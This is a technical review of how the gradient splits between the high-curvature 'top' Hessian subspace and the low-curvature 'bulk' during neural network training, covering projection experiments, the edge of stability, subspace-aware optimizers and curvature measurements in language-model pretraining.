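Lowell (2022), in *There is a Singularity in the Loss Landscape*, trained AlexNet and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using all the images for every step. At regular intervals, Lowell split the gradient into its part along the top nine Hessian eigenvectors and the rest, took one step with each part, and recalculated the loss. The table gives average changes in loss for five of the nine settings, with standard deviations in brackets.

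| Network | Learning rate | Top step | Bulk step |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ReLU | 0.003 | +0.0043 (0.0172) | −0.0041 (0.0010) |
| AlexNet, ReLU | 0.0001 | −0.0012 (0.0043) | −0.0001 (0.0000) |
| AlexNet, tanh | 0.001 | +0.0025 (0.0048) | −0.0017 (0.0010) |
| VGG-16, ReLU | 0.003 | +0.0710 (0.0645) | −0.0256 (0.0111) |
| VGG-16, ReLU | 0.0001 | +0.0011 (0.0064) | −0.0008 (0.0006) |

The bulk step lowered the loss on average in all nine settings, while the top step raised it in seven. In the second row, however, the top step's average reduction was 12 times the bulk step's, though its standard deviation was more than three times that average. Some averages may also come from as few as three measurements.

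Song, Ahn and Yun ran the longer test that Gur-Ari and colleagues had not run in *Does SGD really happen in tiny subspaces?* (2025). They trained a fully connected network on MNIST, a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and a small transformer on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Once the gradient lay mostly in the top subspace, they continued each run in three ways: with ordinary SGD, with every update projected onto the top subspace, and with every update projected onto the bulk subspace.

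The top-only updates stopped reducing the loss. The bulk-only updates reduced it about as well as ordinary SGD, although they discarded most of each gradient. Training was far from finished at the switch, when the convolutional network had an accuracy of about 53% and the transformer about 69%.

Dimlioglu, Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD*, also found that training stalled when updates were limited to the outlier directions, but closely followed normal training when they were limited to the bulk. In their experiment, four workers trained separate copies of a network and averaged their weights every five steps.

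### How a small part of the gradient can do most of the work

The gradient can point almost entirely along a high-curvature direction even when half of the loss comes from a low-curvature one. For example, the loss 50x² + 0.005y² has curvature 100 along x and 0.01 along y. At x = 0.01 and y = 1, the slope is 1 along x and 0.01 along y, so 99.99% of the gradient's squared length is along x. But x and y each contribute 0.005 to the loss. Slope is curvature times distance from the minimum, while loss is half the curvature times that distance squared, so a low-curvature direction in which the minimum is far away makes up a larger share of the loss than of the gradient.

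With a learning rate of 0.01, one step of gradient descent brings x to zero. The loss along y then takes about 3,500 steps to halve. Without noise, the gradient would point along y from the second step on.

Random batches change this by adding an error to the slope along x. Suppose the error has standard deviation 1. A step using the exact slope would take x to zero, so each noisy step leaves x at −0.01 times the latest error, typically 0.01 from the bottom. While y is still near 1, the full-data gradient at such a point is again almost entirely along x. On average, each step removes a loss of 0.005 along x and the noise adds 0.005 back. Top-only updates keep x fluctuating around zero and leave y at 1, so the loss stops falling. Bulk-only updates leave x where it is and reduce y as fast as ordinary SGD does.

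Song and colleagues give a similar example with curvatures of 1,000 and 1. They also tested the role of noise in a real network. When they switched from small batches to the full dataset, the top subspace's share of the gradient quickly fell from nearly 1 to nearly 0. It jumped back when they made the opposite switch.

Gur-Ari and colleagues noticed that gradient descent shrinks the gradient fastest in the directions of highest curvature, so the remaining gradient should lie in the bulk. They rejected that conclusion partly because of a model they could solve exactly, a classifier without hidden layers trained on two clusters with no spread. All but two directions in that model are exactly flat, so the gradient has no component along them and learning can only happen in the top subspace. Their view that learning happens in the top subspace would be right for real networks if near-zero eigenvalues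 meant that the loss was constant in those directions, but the full-batch result is strong evidence that they do not.

### The edge of stability

A large learning rate s can also align the gradient with the outliers, even without minibatch noise. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − sλ. The step crosses the valley when sλ is above 1 and lands higher on the other side when sλ is above 2, so gradient descent is stable only while the sharpness is below 2/s.

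In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that in full-batch training the sharpness often rises to about this limit, 2/s, and then hovers there while the loss continues to fall over the longer run. They called this regime the edge of stability. The top subspace limits the learning rate, but when Song and colleagues repeated their projection test in this regime, they again found that movement in the bulk reduces the loss.

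The two-weight loss ½(ab − 1)² shows why training does not have to diverge at the limit. If e = ab − 1 is the error, one step changes a² − b² to

(a² − b²)(1 − s²e²)

Very small steps keep a² − b² constant, but large swings across the valley reduce this difference, which moves the weights to a flatter part. With step size s = 0.25, the sharpness limit is 8. When training starts from (3, 0.37), near a part of the valley with sharpness 9.1, the swings grow for 11 steps and then die out. The weights settle near (2.56, 0.39), where the sharpness is about 6.7.

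Lowell found that several directions reach the limit together. At a learning rate of 0.0001, where the limit is 20,000, the ninth eigenvalue reached at least 13,900 at some point in every network tested, while the tenth never exceeded 4,900. With two, three or five classes, the number of directions at the limit was again one less than the number of classes.

The size of the outliers therefore depends partly on the learning rate, and the same network can look much sharper if it trains with smaller steps. But the large eigenvalues of Ghorbani and colleagues' ResNet-32 shrank after a cut in the learning rate, perhaps because smaller steps let the network fit its data more confidently.

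### Why outliers slow training

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that outliers slow training partly because the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, limits the learning rate for every direction. Near that limit, each gradient descent step multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by about 1 − 2λ/λ_max. If λ is a ten-thousandth of λ_max, halving the distance takes about 3,500 steps. Training still requires progress in these directions, because near-zero eigenvalues made up almost half of the total curvature in their ResNet-32 without batch normalisation.

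The second is that the gradient barely points towards the final weights. In the same network, nearly all of the gradient was in the top ten directions, and it was almost at right angles to the path towards those weights. In the two-direction example, the downhill direction is likewise about 89 degrees from the straight path to the minimum. With batch normalisation, which suppressed the outliers, the gradient was less concentrated in the top directions and pointed more nearly along the path.

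To test this explanation, they made batch normalisation use the mean and spread of the whole dataset instead of the current batch. As they predicted, the outliers returned. Training also became much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about the same in both versions, so sharpness alone cannot explain the difference in speed. The change may also have affected training in other ways, so the test supports their explanation but does not prove that the outliers caused the slowdown.

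### Different learning rates for the two subspaces

If the top subspace limits the learning rate and most of the progress happens in the bulk, giving each its own learning rate should speed up training. *BSFA* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the top part of each update by one factor and the bulk part by another. In a transformer with 2 million weights, varying the top factor from 0.1 to 3 hardly affected the speed of training, but larger values caused more spikes in the loss. Tripling the bulk part made training considerably faster, but tripling both parts made it diverge.

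With a top factor of 0.5 and a bulk factor of 4, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 took 50 passes through the data to match the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 200. This comparison doesn't count the heavy computation needed to find the Hessian eigenvectors. For larger models, Zhou and colleagues estimate the top subspace from recent updates, which vary most along the steep directions because training swings back and forth there. With this method, language models with 72 million and 134 million weights trained about twice as fast as with AdamW, a standard optimiser. Dimlioglu and colleagues estimate the same subspace from the differences between their workers' weights, which are largest along steep directions because of noise and curvature.

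Removing the top directions completely is riskier. Zakarin and Singh (2025), in *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions*, trained networks with bulk-only updates from the start. In a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing the top ten directions at a learning rate of 0.01 gave test accuracy of 38.6% to 39.0%, compared with 39.7% for SGD. At a learning rate of 0.1, removing the top 20 gave only 20% to 33%, compared with 40.8% for SGD. At larger learning rates, the loss often diverged. In their MNIST runs, the sharpness kept rising instead of levelling off, probably because bulk-only updates remove the oscillations that normally reduce it.

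The outlier directions contribute to learning at the very beginning of training. When Zakarin and Singh restricted updates to these directions at step 30, the loss kept falling until about step 50. Later in training, the outlier part of the update may also help generalisation. When they scaled the outlier and bulk parts separately, increasing the bulk part lowered training loss, but test accuracy was highest in settings that gave relatively more weight to the outlier part.

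### Why the top subspace changes slowly

Both methods recompute the top subspace only every ten steps, which works because the subspace changes slowly. But it can change slowly just because the weights hardly move. In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix* (September 2026), Liao and Kyrillidis therefore divided the change in the subspace by the distance the weights moved. They compared top subspaces of 5 to 20 dimensions in a fully connected network on MNIST and a two-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Only the nine-dimensional subspace, which has one dimension fewer than the number of classes, was stable by this measure.

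In these two networks, the top subspace is almost exactly the span of the differences g_c − g, where g_c is the average gradient for class c and g is the overall gradient. If training takes very small steps, the weights move along −g, so g_c changes at the rate −H_c g, where H_c is the Hessian for class c alone. Only the part of this change that lies outside the subspace can rotate the subspace. That part is small because the curvature outside is small, so the gap between outliers and bulk keeps the subspace steady.

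The explanation omits batch noise and the reason the gap forms. The stability also disappeared in a three-layer convolutional network with batch normalisation, where the spectrum had no clear gap and the class gradients accounted for only about 60% of the top subspace. Methods that treat the two subspaces differently may therefore depend on the architecture.

### Curvature during language-model training

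In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (February 2026), Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues measure curvature without computing the Hessian. They increase the learning rate for a single update until the step raises the loss, and define the critical sharpness as 2/s_c, where s_c is the learning rate at which this happens. Measuring this usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss. For gradient descent on a quadratic loss, critical sharpness is a weighted average of the Hessian eigenvalues, where each weight is the square of the gradient's component along that eigenvector. It therefore approaches the largest eigenvalue as the gradient aligns with the top eigenvector, and can be much smaller otherwise.

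Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales the step for each weight, so the relevant curvature is that of the Hessian rescaled in the same way. With Adam's common momentum setting of 0.9 and no weight decay, the stability limit on this Hessian's largest eigenvalue, the rescaled sharpness, is 38/s instead of 2/s, where s is the learning rate. In small transformers, Kalra and colleagues found that the rescaled sharpness fell as the learning rate rose, stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose as the learning rate fell.

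They also measured critical sharpness in OLMo-2 7B, using checkpoints from 4 trillion tokens of pretraining and then 50 billion tokens of more specialised training. The sharpness fell quickly at first and then rose through both stages. The learning rate was falling for most of that time, which raised the limit on sharpness.

In *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) describe early training as a move from sharp regions to flat ones. In models with 93 million and 170 million weights, the largest Hessian eigenvalues were high after the first update and then fell steeply. They argue that this is why training needs a warm-up, a period in which the learning rate rises gradually, and why a higher peak rate needs a longer warm-up.

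The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kalra and colleagues also saw an early fall, and Zhou and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, which removes one cause of a later rise. In the second phase of training, Zhou and colleagues found that the loss curved less along a random direction when batches were smaller. Curvature along a random direction mostly reflects the average eigenvalue, so batch noise may affect the bulk as well as the outliers.

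Neither study separates progress in the top subspace from progress in the bulk. For language models, the main evidence on that point is the faster training in *BSFA*, where the models had at most 134 million weights.

### What low curvature leaves out

A direction can have a near-zero eigenvalue throughout training and still account for much of the fall in loss, because the Hessian's eigenvalues measure curvature rather than slope. For example, the loss 50x² − 0.01y has eigenvalues of 100 and 0 everywhere, but increasing y by 100 lowers the loss by 1. Song and colleagues similarly picture training as movement along the gently falling floor of a steep valley.

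Not every direction in the bulk contributes to training progress. The gradient has no component along an exact symmetry of the loss, so gradient descent makes no first-order progress there. The progress in the bulk must come from other directions. The projection experiments do not identify them, because they remove only the top few eigenvectors and keep everything else, from moderately curved directions to exactly flat ones.

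Training may need only a small part of the bulk. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) studies the matrix of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the initial ones. It defines the "bulk" as the directions in which a small change to the initial weights remains almost the same after training, and reports that training confined to these directions makes no progress. This bulk is different from the Hessian's, so the result does not necessarily contradict Song and colleagues. Training confined to either of two subspaces outside this bulk, with about 750 and 1,000 dimensions, reached nearly the usual test loss. Finding these subspaces requires information from a complete training run, which the Hessian eigenvalues at a single point do not provide.
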